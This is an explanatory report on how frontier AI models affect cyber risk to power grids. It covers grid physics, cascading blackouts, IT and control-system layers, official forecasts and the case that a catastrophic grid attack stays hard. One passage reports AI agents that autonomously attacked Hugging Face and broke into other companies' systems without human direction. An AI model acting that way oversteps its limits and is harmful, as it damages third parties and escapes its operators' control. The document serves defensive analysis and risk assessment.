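# Advanced AI, cyber defence and energy security

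## How power grids are run and how failures spread

Energy security is the steady supply of energy at a price people can pay. Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems, detecting and containing those who get in, and restoring what they damage. Energy security now depends partly on cyber defence, because networked computers monitor and control much of the equipment that generates and delivers electricity. This connection has drawn new attention since frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, became able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. How much that ability matters for the power supply depends on the models and on what keeps the grid running, how it fails, and how far an attacker could push it towards failure through its computers.

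The usual definitions of energy security come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA's *Energy security* describes the goal as "the uninterrupted availability of energy sources at an affordable price". For electricity, the IEA's *Electricity security matters more than ever* adds the ability to withstand disturbances and recover from them. According to the trade journal Power Magazine, that definition covers three things: adequacy, meaning enough supply to meet total demand; operational security, roughly the ability to stay stable after a failure; and resilience, the ability to absorb a larger shock and recover. A country with plenty of power stations can still lose its supply in minutes, because adequacy does not provide operational security or resilience.

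### Keeping supply equal to demand

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, even with the batteries added in recent years, so generators have to produce power at the instant customers use it. Frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, shows how well supply matches demand. The standard is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. NERC is the corporation that sets reliability standards for North America's bulk power system, the large generators and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares each interconnected grid to a single large machine, in which the conventional generators all spin in step and frequency is the machine's speed. The generators speed up when supply exceeds demand, and they slow down when customers draw more power than the power stations put in, because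 the difference comes out of the energy stored in their spinning parts.

Losing a big generator is an everyday event, and the grid responds in several stages. In the first seconds, the inertia of the remaining machines slows the fall in frequency. Over the next minute, governors, which NERC likens to a car's cruise control, feed more steam, gas or water to the turbines. This stops the fall but does not return frequency to 60 hertz. The control centre does that over the following minutes, using software that compares supply with demand every few seconds and sends new instructions to selected power stations. After about ten minutes, operators bring reserves into place for the next failure.

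These layers differ in how much they depend on communications. Inertia is a physical effect and a governor responds to the frequency at its own power station, so neither needs outside messages. The slower layers depend on data links and control-centre software. If a control centre can no longer monitor its grid, the grid does not collapse immediately, but operators lose the means to correct deviations.

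Protective relays also work automatically. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading leaves a set range. On a power line, its main purpose is to cut off a short circuit before it destroys equipment, which the relay can do in less than a tenth of a second. At a power station, relays disconnect the generator when voltage or frequency strays far enough to damage it. Under-frequency relays carry out load shedding, which means disconnecting whole blocks of customers when frequency drops too low, so that the remaining supply can meet the remaining demand.

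### The N-1 rule

With a few expensive exceptions, operators cannot choose which lines power flows through. It divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance. This is very important in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into the 2003 outage across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. If one line goes out of service, its share of the power shifts immediately to the others, even if they lack the capacity to carry it. A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags towards whatever is beneath it. Operators mainly correct this indirectly, by raising output at one power station and lowering it at another until the flows change.

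Power flows shift immediately after a failure, but operators need minutes to correct them, so they have to prepare beforehand. The N-1 rule (N components, minus one) requires them to run the grid so that losing its most important generator or line would leave everything else within emergency limits. After a failure, the rule applies again to what is left, and operators must identify the new worst loss. Under the North American policy in force in 2003, they had 30 minutes to get the system into a state that could survive that loss. In some areas, operators prepare for two simultaneous losses, for instance around a dense city or where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

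The rule assumes that large components rarely fail and mostly fail independently, so two big failures within half an hour should be rare. This assumption is reasonable for worn-out equipment, but weaker for storms or a software fault shared by many sites. It does not hold for an attacker who could open several well-chosen breakers at once.

### A cascade in three lines

An invented example shows what the rule prevents. A city needs 1,400 megawatts (MW). Its own power stations supply 400 MW, and three lines from distant plants carry the other 1,000 MW. Lines A and B are identical, and each has a limit of 500 MW. Line C has twice the impedance of either, so it carries half as much power as each, and its limit is 250 MW.

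| Line | Limit (MW) | Flow with all lines in service (MW) | Flow after A trips (MW) | Flow after B trips (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 500 | 400 | 667 | 0 |
| C | 250 | 200 | 333 | 1,000 |

At the start, every line runs at 80 per cent of its limit and nothing looks wrong. The city could safely lose line C, since A and B would then carry 500 MW each, but it could not safely lose line A.

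1. Line A sags into a tree. The contact causes a short circuit, and relays disconnect the line, as they should.
2. Its 400 MW moves to B and C, which now carry a third more than their limits.
3. Line B overheats and sags in its turn, or a relay reacts to the overload first. Either way B is gone.
4. Line C now has 1,000 MW on a limit of 250, and its relay opens it almost at once.
5. The city has 400 MW of generation for 1,400 MW of demand, and frequency plunges. Relays start to shed load, but they would have to cut off 1,000 MW, about 70 per cent of the city's demand, within seconds. Suppose they manage 700.
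6. Demand is still 300 MW above supply. Frequency keeps falling until the local power stations disconnect to save their turbines, and the city goes dark.

Only line A ever had a fault. Everything after that was healthy equipment protecting itself.

An operator who followed the N-1 rule would have imported no more than 750 MW and had the local stations produce the other 250, provided they had that much to spare. The loss of A would then have put 500 MW on B and 250 MW on C, exactly their limits. If B failed next, C alone could bring in only 250 MW, so within half an hour of losing A the city would have to find another 500 MW nearby or cut demand. Following the rule means leaving 500 MW of the three lines' combined 1,250 MW capacity unused.

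### Two real cascades

The 2003 blackout followed this course on a much larger scale. From 15:05 on 14 August, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio failed one after another, some after touching trees that the utility had not kept trimmed. At 16:05:57 an important line between two substations, Sammis and Star, disconnected even though it had no short circuit. Many line relays divide voltage by current, and a low result normally means a fault. A badly overloaded line also produces a low result, because its current is high and its voltage sags, so the relay disconnects it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that relays reacting to overloads in this way made the cascade spread faster and further.

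The early failures came slowly, but the last stage, from about 16:09, took three minutes. When Michigan and Ohio lost their connections to the west and south, the power serving them reversed direction around Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 350 MW to 3,700 MW in roughly a second. Frequency in Detroit later fell by 2 hertz per second. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Operators cannot intervene at that speed, so they needed to act in the hour before. During that hour, staff at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy were working without their alarm system, which had failed at about 14:14, according to the control-room log, and was fixed by a full restart early the next morning. The cascade began with trees and power lines, but this computer fault helped it spread.

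The cascade stopped because disturbances weaken with distance and dense networks of very high-voltage lines absorbed the swings. Most of New England separated into an electrical island, which had enough generation to keep running after automatic load shedding. The protection systems that spread a cascade also limit it and prevent damage to equipment. A generator that disconnects in time can start again, whereas one that burns out may take far longer to replace.

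Grids can collapse from failed voltage control as well as from overloaded lines. This happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, in a blackout that affected around 60 million people, according to Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the expert panel blamed a "perfect storm of multiple factors", including the system's inability to control excessive voltage. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain* also lists oscillations and "cascading generator disconnections". As with the three lines, one failure can lead to another, since a generator that disconnects because of high voltage can take away some of the equipment that was holding voltage down. The board chair of Europe's association of grid operators said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The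 Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*. Because grids can collapse without an attack, a large blackout is plausible in principle, but it is also poor evidence of an attack.

### From the office to the breaker

A utility uses two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and personnel records. Operational technology (OT) monitors and runs physical equipment. A 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how OT works. A sensor measures something, such as the voltage at a substation. A controller compares the reading with a target and sends an instruction to a breaker, valve or motor. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer built for this purpose. Over long distances, a supervisory system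 known as SCADA collects readings from hundreds of these devices and displays them in a control room, where operators watch the whole network and can send commands back.

OT stays in service far longer than office equipment. NIST puts the typical life of IT components at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15, with some systems passing 20. Saving money is only one reason owners keep OT so long. They buy it for one particular process, often from a single vendor whose contract may forbid other firms' software. The vendor and then the utility must test each security update, and installing it can mean an outage that the owner must schedule days or weeks ahead. Some devices lack the memory for security software, and others run operating systems that their makers no longer support. Even rebooting a controller may interrupt the process it controls. OT engineers therefore put safety and continuous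 operation first and the secrecy of data last, whereas offices tend to put secrecy first.

Several barriers separate a utility's business software from the systems that run the grid. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez et al., 2026) describes them with the Purdue model, a standard scheme that sorts systems into numbered levels. Business software sits at levels 4 and 5. Below it is a buffer zone that is meant to prevent any direct connection to the lower levels. Level 3 handles scheduling and performance monitoring, level 2 is the SCADA system, level 1 holds the PLCs and other field controllers, and level 0 is the physical equipment, including the breakers.

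An intruder with a stolen email password is at the top of that scheme. To open a breaker, they would have to get through the buffer zone, gain control of a system with authority over field equipment, and work out what each device does in a network built piecemeal over decades. Even then, one open breaker is the kind of loss that the N-1 rule covers. A wide and lasting blackout would require several well-chosen losses at once and some way to stop operators from closing the breakers again. Reports that hackers have "breached a utility" usually omit which level they reached, although the severity of a breach depends mostly on that level.

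However, the barriers are weaker in practice than on the diagram. Utilities have connected OT to their office networks for remote maintenance, billing and data analysis. Many older industrial protocols do not check who sent a command, so the receiving device cannot distinguish a forged command from a real one. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues also point to newer companies that coordinate large numbers of rooftop panels and batteries over the internet, bypassing the traditional layers completely.

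### Why both are macro-level risks

Cyber defence and the electricity supply are both macro-level risk domains, meaning society-wide systems whose safety depends on many owners and connections rather than on any one product. Nobody can recall a grid the way a manufacturer recalls a defective kettle, and size is only part of the reason.

Part of the risk comes from shared components. Operational technology (OT) once ran on specialised hardware and proprietary protocols. It increasingly uses the same computers, operating systems and network software as ordinary IT systems, so a single flaw can exist in thousands of organisations that have never dealt with one another. This is also true outside the energy sector. For example, a hospital and a water company may depend on the same remote-access product, and neither can fix a flaw in it alone.

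Failures also spread because the grid and other services depend on one another. NIST gives the example of a grid operator that loses the microwave links its SCADA system relies on. Without monitoring, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, the imbalance spreads, and the blackout reaches refineries, gas production and water treatment, some of which support the grid in turn. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, treat the modern grid as coupled layers of physical equipment, information and markets. They warn that assessing resilience along any one dimension will miss the damage when failures occur along several at once. A utility could pass separate tests of its hardware and its network and still be unprepared for both to fail together.

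Ownership is scattered as well. The United States has more than 7,300 power plants and thousands of utilities, and over 80 per cent of its energy infrastructure is privately owned, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each owner decides how much to spend on its own protection, although its neighbours share the consequences.

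Those consequences can be far larger than the owner's loss. In 2021 criminals infected the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the US East Coast's fuel, with ransomware, a program that locks up data until the victim pays. The company shut the pipeline for five days to contain the attack. CSIS puts the company's direct cost at about $4.5 million in ransom, and the wider cost, including costs to drivers, airlines and hauliers, at between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on defence from everyone else's point of view. The case also shows that an attack on office systems, rather than control systems, can stop the fuel supply, because Colonial no longer trusted its own network enough to keep pumping.

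### What an AI agent changes

Earlier hacking tools were fixed programs. Industroyer, the malware that cut power in Kyiv for an hour in December 2016, could send valid commands in several industrial protocols and act without a human at the controls, but people who knew the equipment had written all of it in advance. A frontier model working as an agent is given a goal rather than a script, along with the means to run commands on a computer. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, and may continue for hours. If an approach fails, it can try another or write a new program for software it wasn't prepared for. It can supply some of the expertise that an attacker once had to hire or spend years acquiring, and its user can run many copies at once. It still makes mistakes, and it still needs a way into the network and past the barriers between a utility's office computers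 and the systems that control its breakers. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws in their systems before attackers find them.

People disagree about what follows from this. Some think widespread disruption is near, while others think a catastrophic attack on a grid remains very hard. Some think AI can give defenders the advantage, and others think reliance on AI and data centres is itself a risk to the grid.

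## The view that widespread disruption is near

Most people who expect disruption soon predict frequent attacks on banks, hospitals, water companies and electricity suppliers, rather than a single blackout across a continent. They expect these attacks to become so common that people plan around outages as they plan around storms. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a column for the news site Axios, described 2027 in these terms after speaking to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cyber security. Some of these leaders want AI development to go faster and others want to stop it, but all of them expected constant, highly disruptive attacks on companies and infrastructure over the following 18 months.

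### The argument

The argument starts with how quickly models are improving. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which two recent OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model had always failed. A utility that judged itself safe in 2025 was therefore assessing its defences against much weaker attackers.

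The ability also spreads. AISI estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best commercial models by four to six months. A company can ban a hacker from its own service, but it cannot monitor or withdraw a model that the hacker runs privately. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, discussed how governments could train such models further to make "billion-dollar cyber weapons". Less skilled attackers can use ready-made tools. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 about a free program that lets such attackers automate attacks with AI agents.

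Infrastructure already has many weaknesses, so attackers may not need new techniques. *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (Burrows, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" in a speech on 3 November 2026. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, told the computing society BCS that the risk is greater in infrastructure because many industrial control systems date from a time when designers gave security little thought. The NCSC's annual report, published on the day of Horne's speech, predicted that attackers would use AI mostly to scale up existing methods and less to find new flaws. That prediction may be too cautious, because shortly before the report came out, researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70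 per cent of the world's websites depend on, and governments and companies had rushed to install the fixes.

Hostile governments already want access to critical infrastructure. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure or organisations connected to it, and linked about three-quarters of them to states, according to Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г*, a Bulgarian news report. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, has been inside American water, energy, transport and communications networks for more than five years, according to Vzglyad's *Axios* (2026), a Russian summary of VandeHei and Allen's column. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change what such attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale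 at which they pursue it.

If this is right, governments will have less need to ration their expert hackers among targets, and criminal gangs without such experts will no longer have to settle for easy targets. For Axios' *The Big One* (2026), a reporter asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several pointed to utilities. The article argued that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises simply by speeding up attackers' existing tools. Speed and scale matter particularly for a power grid because the N-1 rule offers little protection if someone runs the same agents against dozens of utilities on the same night.

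The premises support a forecast of more break-ins much better than a forecast of more blackouts, because an intruder still has to get from the office network to the breakers. A government that has had access for five years without using it also presumably has reasons, such as fear of retaliation, that better software does not remove. One expert interviewed for Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* expected a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because using the best tools on everything would waste them. Criminals are less restrained because they profit directly from disruption. They don't need to reach a breaker to cause it, as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown showed, so for them the step from easier hacking to interrupted supply is fairly short.

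### Outages that defenders cause

In November 2026, a global Microsoft outage, a halt to US air travel and a fault at the bank Chase occurred within two weeks. VandeHei and Allen called them a mild preview of what experts expect. They reported that most of these failures seemed to come from companies and government agencies trying to secure their systems against future attacks. Their interviewees expected regular outages even in the best case, because every large organisation would be changing its software in a hurry and some would make mistakes.

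Geller (2026) reports in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that a trade group for infrastructure operators took the same view of the outages. Utilities are especially exposed because their controllers are hard to update safely. If outages from rushed repairs count as disruption, the forecast could come true in 2027 without any successful attack on a power company. Anyone checking it later will need to separate outages caused by repairs from those caused by attacks.

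### What the main assessments forecast

The official and industry warnings of 2026 differ more than their headlines suggest. On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Its most quoted line is "The timeline is not years, it is months." The line follows a sentence about frontier models transforming both attack and defence, so "months" refers to what models will be able to do, not to the date of a major attack. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted it as the time until models with advanced hacking skills are publicly available. The agencies gave no probability, cited no evidence and did not mention electricity, although they warned that slow patching is especially risky for operational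 systems with long update cycles.

Two months later, on 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter supported by Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* said that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months", and that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare. It listed hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet as at risk. Like the Five Eyes agencies, it left out the power supply and offered no data.

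OpenAI did have relevant evidence. One day earlier it had published a technical report on a July incident in which its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to TechInformed, an independent assessment by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI found that capable agents could break into other companies' systems without human direction. The incident strongly supports the claim that agents can carry out a long attack by themselves, but it involved a technology company's servers, so it provides little evidence about attacks on substations.

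In its annual report of 3 November, the NCSC considered it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. British intelligence analysts conventionally use "highly likely" for a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. One ransomware attack on a power company's office computers, using malware that AI had helped to write or run, might fulfil this forecast without interrupting the electricity supply.

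The NCSC's advice of 1 December is narrower and better supported, because it rests on the AISI tests. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reported. He expected open-weight models to match them during 2027. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and advised them to patch flaws within hours. He cautioned that the tests did not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and its simulated network had no human defenders. Haigh's estimate concerns office networks, which in a utility are separated from the circuit breakers by several barriers.

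VandeHei and Allen's column makes the broadest forecast of the five and provides the least evidence that a reader can check. They described the expectations as "assumptions based on private intelligence and an understanding of AI's capabilities", named few of their interviewees and did not explain how they had chosen them. Unanimity among 50 people is striking, but anyone picking 50 leaders to ask about cyber risk would probably find many who already worry about it. In October, the same outlet had reported that many AI industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. Ya Libnan reprinted that article as *AI companies plot “the day after* (2026). The two articles draw on similar circles, so they are not two separate findings.

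### One in three and 4 per cent

Two forecasters estimated the probability of a disruptive attack. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates wrote in November 2026, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that it was managing money on "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which pooled many people's probability estimates, gave a final figure of 4 per cent in *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), and the event did not happen.

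| | Bridgewater, as quoted | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | One in three | 4 per cent, just before the deadline |
| Period | One year from November 2026 | 19 December 2025 to 30 June 2026 |
| Attacker | Anyone | A state or a group with ties to one |
| Role of AI | Not specified | Substantial, according to credible reports |
| Damage | "Economically destabilizing" | For example, a two-hour outage or a loss above $1 million |
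| Place | Not specified | Any of 19 G20 countries |
| Forecasters | One investment firm | 67 people |
| Result | Open until November 2027 | Did not happen |

Most of the gap between the numbers comes from differences between the questions rather than from a sharp disagreement. RAND's question required far less damage than Bridgewater's, which should have made a "yes" more likely, but its other conditions made one less likely. A government, a major security company or a similar body had to link the attack to a state, and credible reports had to describe it as AI-enabled, all before July. Investigators often need months to identify an attacker, so an attack in June could easily have missed the deadline. Attacks by criminals did not count, however much harm they did, and neither did shutdowns that a company ordered purely as a precaution. A repeat of the Colonial Pipeline case with AI would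 therefore probably have resolved as "no", because criminals carried out the original attack and the company itself stopped the fuel. Bridgewater's question could count such a repeat if the economic damage were large enough.

The timing of the 4 per cent estimate matters even more, because it was the last one before the question closed, when the forecasters already knew that six months had passed without a qualifying event. Someone who had believed all along that the risk was one in three per year, spread evenly, would have put it at about 18 per cent at the start of a six-month period and below 1 per cent with a week to go. Even a worried forecaster should have given a low number at the end, so the estimate cannot show that the crowd thought the danger was small in December 2025.

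The outcome is more informative than the percentage. Nothing qualified in the first half of 2026, even though the question covered 19 large countries and everything from power plants to food supply, and a two-hour outage could have been enough. This counts against the claim that AI had already made disruptive state attacks routine by then. It is weaker evidence about 2027, when Haigh expects attackers to be able to download models as capable as those AISI tested.

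Bridgewater's figure comes without a definition of "economically destabilizing", so people could still disagree in November 2027 about whether the predicted event had happened. An investor's working assumption may also differ from its best guess, because a fund can lose much more by being unprepared for a crash than by buying protection it turns out not to need. However, the firm has money at stake, unlike most people who make predictions about cyberattacks.

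### Who benefits from the warnings

Many of the people giving these warnings sell what they recommend. The open letter advised every organisation to use cheaper AI models for broad security checks and frontier models for the hardest problems, and it asked governments to fund cyber defence. Among the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell such models, and CrowdStrike sells security software. TechInformed noted that the letter set no deadlines and bound nobody to do anything. Horacio Rozanski, one of the few people VandeHei and Allen named, called the recent outages the "fog before the war". He runs Booz Allen, which sells cyber security services to the US government.

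Government agencies have interests too. Ten days before Horne's speech, the British government had announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", £70 million for a centre to track vulnerabilities, and a new AI security centre for the NCSC to run, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An agency that plays down a threat finds it harder to win such budgets, and it takes most of the blame if an attack then succeeds. Secrecy makes the problem worse. The NCSC explains in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* that its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. That may well make them more accurate, but outsiders can't tell how much of a judgement depends on the classified material.

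Earlier warnings have a mixed record. In January 2025 Goldilock, a British start-up that sells protection for infrastructure, predicted that AI agents would be running malware within two years, according to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025). The prediction was a sales pitch, but it was roughly right about the technology. By November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. Forecasts of the damage have been less accurate. The interview with Saxe addressed why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never came. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was privately telling US officials that its Mythos model made large-scale attacks much more likely that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then agreed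 that a "world-shaking cyberattack" in 2026 was "totally possible", according to SoylentNews. In late November, VandeHei and Allen still described the worst attacks as yet to come.

Defenders of the warnings reply that self-interest cannot explain who agrees with them. Infrastructure operators have to pay for better security, yet their own trade group has also raised the alarm. Visa and Mastercard signed the open letter alongside the technology companies, according to The Irish Times (2026). In May the International Monetary Fund, which has no security product to sell, called AI-powered threats to the financial system "inevitable", according to Geo News' *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). Dagens PS's *Centralbankschefen varnar* reported that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to global finance, told G20 ministers in August that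 cyber risk from frontier models was the more immediate of two threats it described. AI companies also risk giving lawmakers a reason to restrict them when they advertise how dangerous their products are.

Horne's own statements support this reply. In the spring of 2026 he told Sky News that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because new models were "not finding new attacks", according to Radio Royal. An official who only wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to say that. By November he was warning that company leaders might have to explain why "lights aren't on". He still said that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but he now thought attackers could find and use more old weaknesses.

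This agreement is evidence, but weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. The Five Eyes agencies stress how closely they share intelligence, so their six signatures may rest on the same evidence. Many of the other signatories read the same test results and talk to the same AI companies. Agreement between rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger evidence, since either could gain by dismissing the other's claims as hype. All these groups agree that attacks will soon become more frequent and more capable, and AISI's published tests and the Hugging Face incident support that much without any secret intelligence.

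They agree far less about how severe the disruption would be. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Even VandeHei and Allen's column was fairly restrained about electricity. According to Inc. Russia, the column said that probably only a nation-state could black out a whole region, and that America's thousands of separate utilities could keep the damage from spreading beyond one region.

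## The view that a catastrophic grid attack remains very hard

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* argues that someone can expect disruptive cyberattacks every week and still doubt that anyone could black out a large part of the United States for seven days. Matthew van der Merwe wrote the report, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. It examines one scenario, an AI-enabled attack on the US grid that does $100 billion of economic damage.

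On this view, a catastrophic attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week. An attacker could try to do this by damaging critical equipment, or by setting off a cascading blackout and then stopping operators from ending it. Both routes are hard because the attacker must combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and neither depends on a single difficult technical step that a better AI model might suddenly supply. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside a war.

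### A hundred million people for a week

At $100 billion, a seven-day blackout affecting 100 million people costs about $143 per person per day. If a day without power costs twice that, a blackout half the size would also cost $100 billion, so the premise depends on the daily cost.

Van der Merwe puts the required disruption four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, above any grid cyberattack on record. The December 2015 attack on three Ukrainian distribution companies can be used to check this figure. It cut off about 225,000 customers, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), written for a US programme on OT security. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to notes on OT security from LMU (2026). Each customer is an account, which may serve a whole family. At 2.5 people per account, about 560,000 people lost power, for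 a total of 23,000 to 140,000 person-days. The $100 billion blackout would be between 5,000 and 30,000 times larger. Treating each account as one person gives 12,000 to 75,000 times, so "four orders of magnitude" is a fair description either way.

Blackouts without an attacker have come much closer to catastrophe than attacks have. The 2003 North American blackout affected about 50 million people. Most had power again within 48 hours and all within a week, according to *Quantifying Improbability*, a Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory study (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018). The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal affected some 60 million, but power was back almost everywhere by the next morning.

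Nothing on record matches the scale of van der Merwe's scenario, but insurers have imagined something similar. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the Lloyd's insurance market and the University of Cambridge, describes malware that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and causes a blackout affecting 93 million people across 15 states and Washington DC. The Cambridge researchers, who worked out three versions of increasing severity, called the scenario improbable and meant it as a stress test for insurers, not a prediction.

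| Blackout | People affected | Average time without power | Person-days (millions) | Share of 700 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 560,000 (estimate) | 1 to 6 hours | 0.02 to 0.14 | At most 0.02% |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | 1 to 2 days (assumed) | 50 to 100 | 7 to 14% |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 60 million | 0.5 to 1 day (assumed) | 30 to 60 | 4 to 9% |
| Lloyd's, mildest version | 93 million | 3.8 days | 352 | 50% |
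| Lloyd's, middle version | 93 million | 8.1 days | 751 | 107% |
| Lloyd's, most severe version | 93 million | 13.8 days | 1,286 | 184% |

The 2003 blackout affected half as many people as the $100 billion scenario requires, and the 2025 blackout affected slightly more than half. Both fell far short of $100 billion, mainly because they ended quickly.

The Lloyd's figures also provide a check on the $143. Direct losses in the three versions are $60.9 billion, $130.2 billion and $222.8 billion, and each is equivalent to about $173 per person-day in 2015 dollars. At that rate, a blackout affecting 93 million people would cause $100 billion in losses in a little over six days, which is close to van der Merwe's estimate. Lee and colleagues cite a cost of $7 billion for the 2003 blackout, or $70 to $140 per person-day in the prices of the time, depending on how long the average person was without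 power. These crude estimates agree to within a factor of three.

Whether a "$100 billion attack" is nearly impossible or merely very difficult depends partly on which losses are counted. Lloyd's also estimates the output that the whole economy would lose over five years, at $243 billion in the mildest version and more than $1 trillion in the worst. On the mildest version's figures, each day that one person is without power costs nearly $700 in lost output, so an outage affecting 93 million people would need to last only about a day and a half for losses to pass $100 billion.

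In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) draws on long experience in the insurance industry and considers the Lloyd's loss estimates much too high. The 2003 blackout cost less than $10 billion, and Johansmeyer finds it hard to see how doubling the number of people affected could multiply the cost more than 24 times. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets five years of lost output against an estimate from February 2004 and ignores how much longer the imagined blackout lasts. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, the direct loss is about nine times the 2003 figure, but there are three and a half to seven times as many person-days without power, and prices rose in the 12 years between. Johansmeyer's criticism is a good reason to distrust the five-year figures, but a much weaker reason to distrust the direct losses, which are the ones that resemble van der Merwe's.

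### What keeps the power off

Opening a breaker damages no equipment, so if an intruder does it, staff can close the breaker again from the control room or, if they can't use their computers, by driving to the substation. Restarting a grid after a total blackout takes longer because operators have to bring back power stations and customers in small steps while keeping supply equal to demand, but it still usually takes only hours or days.

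Large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near customers, are hard to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build many of them to order for a particular site, and a replacement may take a year or more to arrive. If an attack destroyed enough of them, operators could not restore the supply by closing breakers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, Russian cyberattacks caused some short, limited interruptions, but physical strikes, mostly on substations and their transformers, brought the grid to the brink of collapse in late 2022.

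An attacker without missiles would have to do such damage through the control systems. Protective relays are there to prevent it, and the attacker would have to defeat them site by site, on equipment that varies. Even in the Lloyd's scenario, where the attackers infect more than 100 control rooms, they fail to defeat the relays at 57 per cent of them. An attacker could cause a cascade without breaking equipment, but would then have to keep interfering for days while operators, now aware that something is wrong, disconnect their computers and work by hand.

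In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, the broken generators are out of service for three and a half months on average, yet half of the affected area has power within three days because the attack damages only about 7 per cent of the region's large generators. Parts of New York City stay dark for up to two weeks, mainly because the owners of healthy power stations would rather lose revenue than risk reconnecting their generators before they know what destroyed the others. An attacker might therefore cause a long blackout with fairly limited damage, provided that nobody could explain it. This also suggests that fast diagnosis would shorten a blackout even without new transformers.

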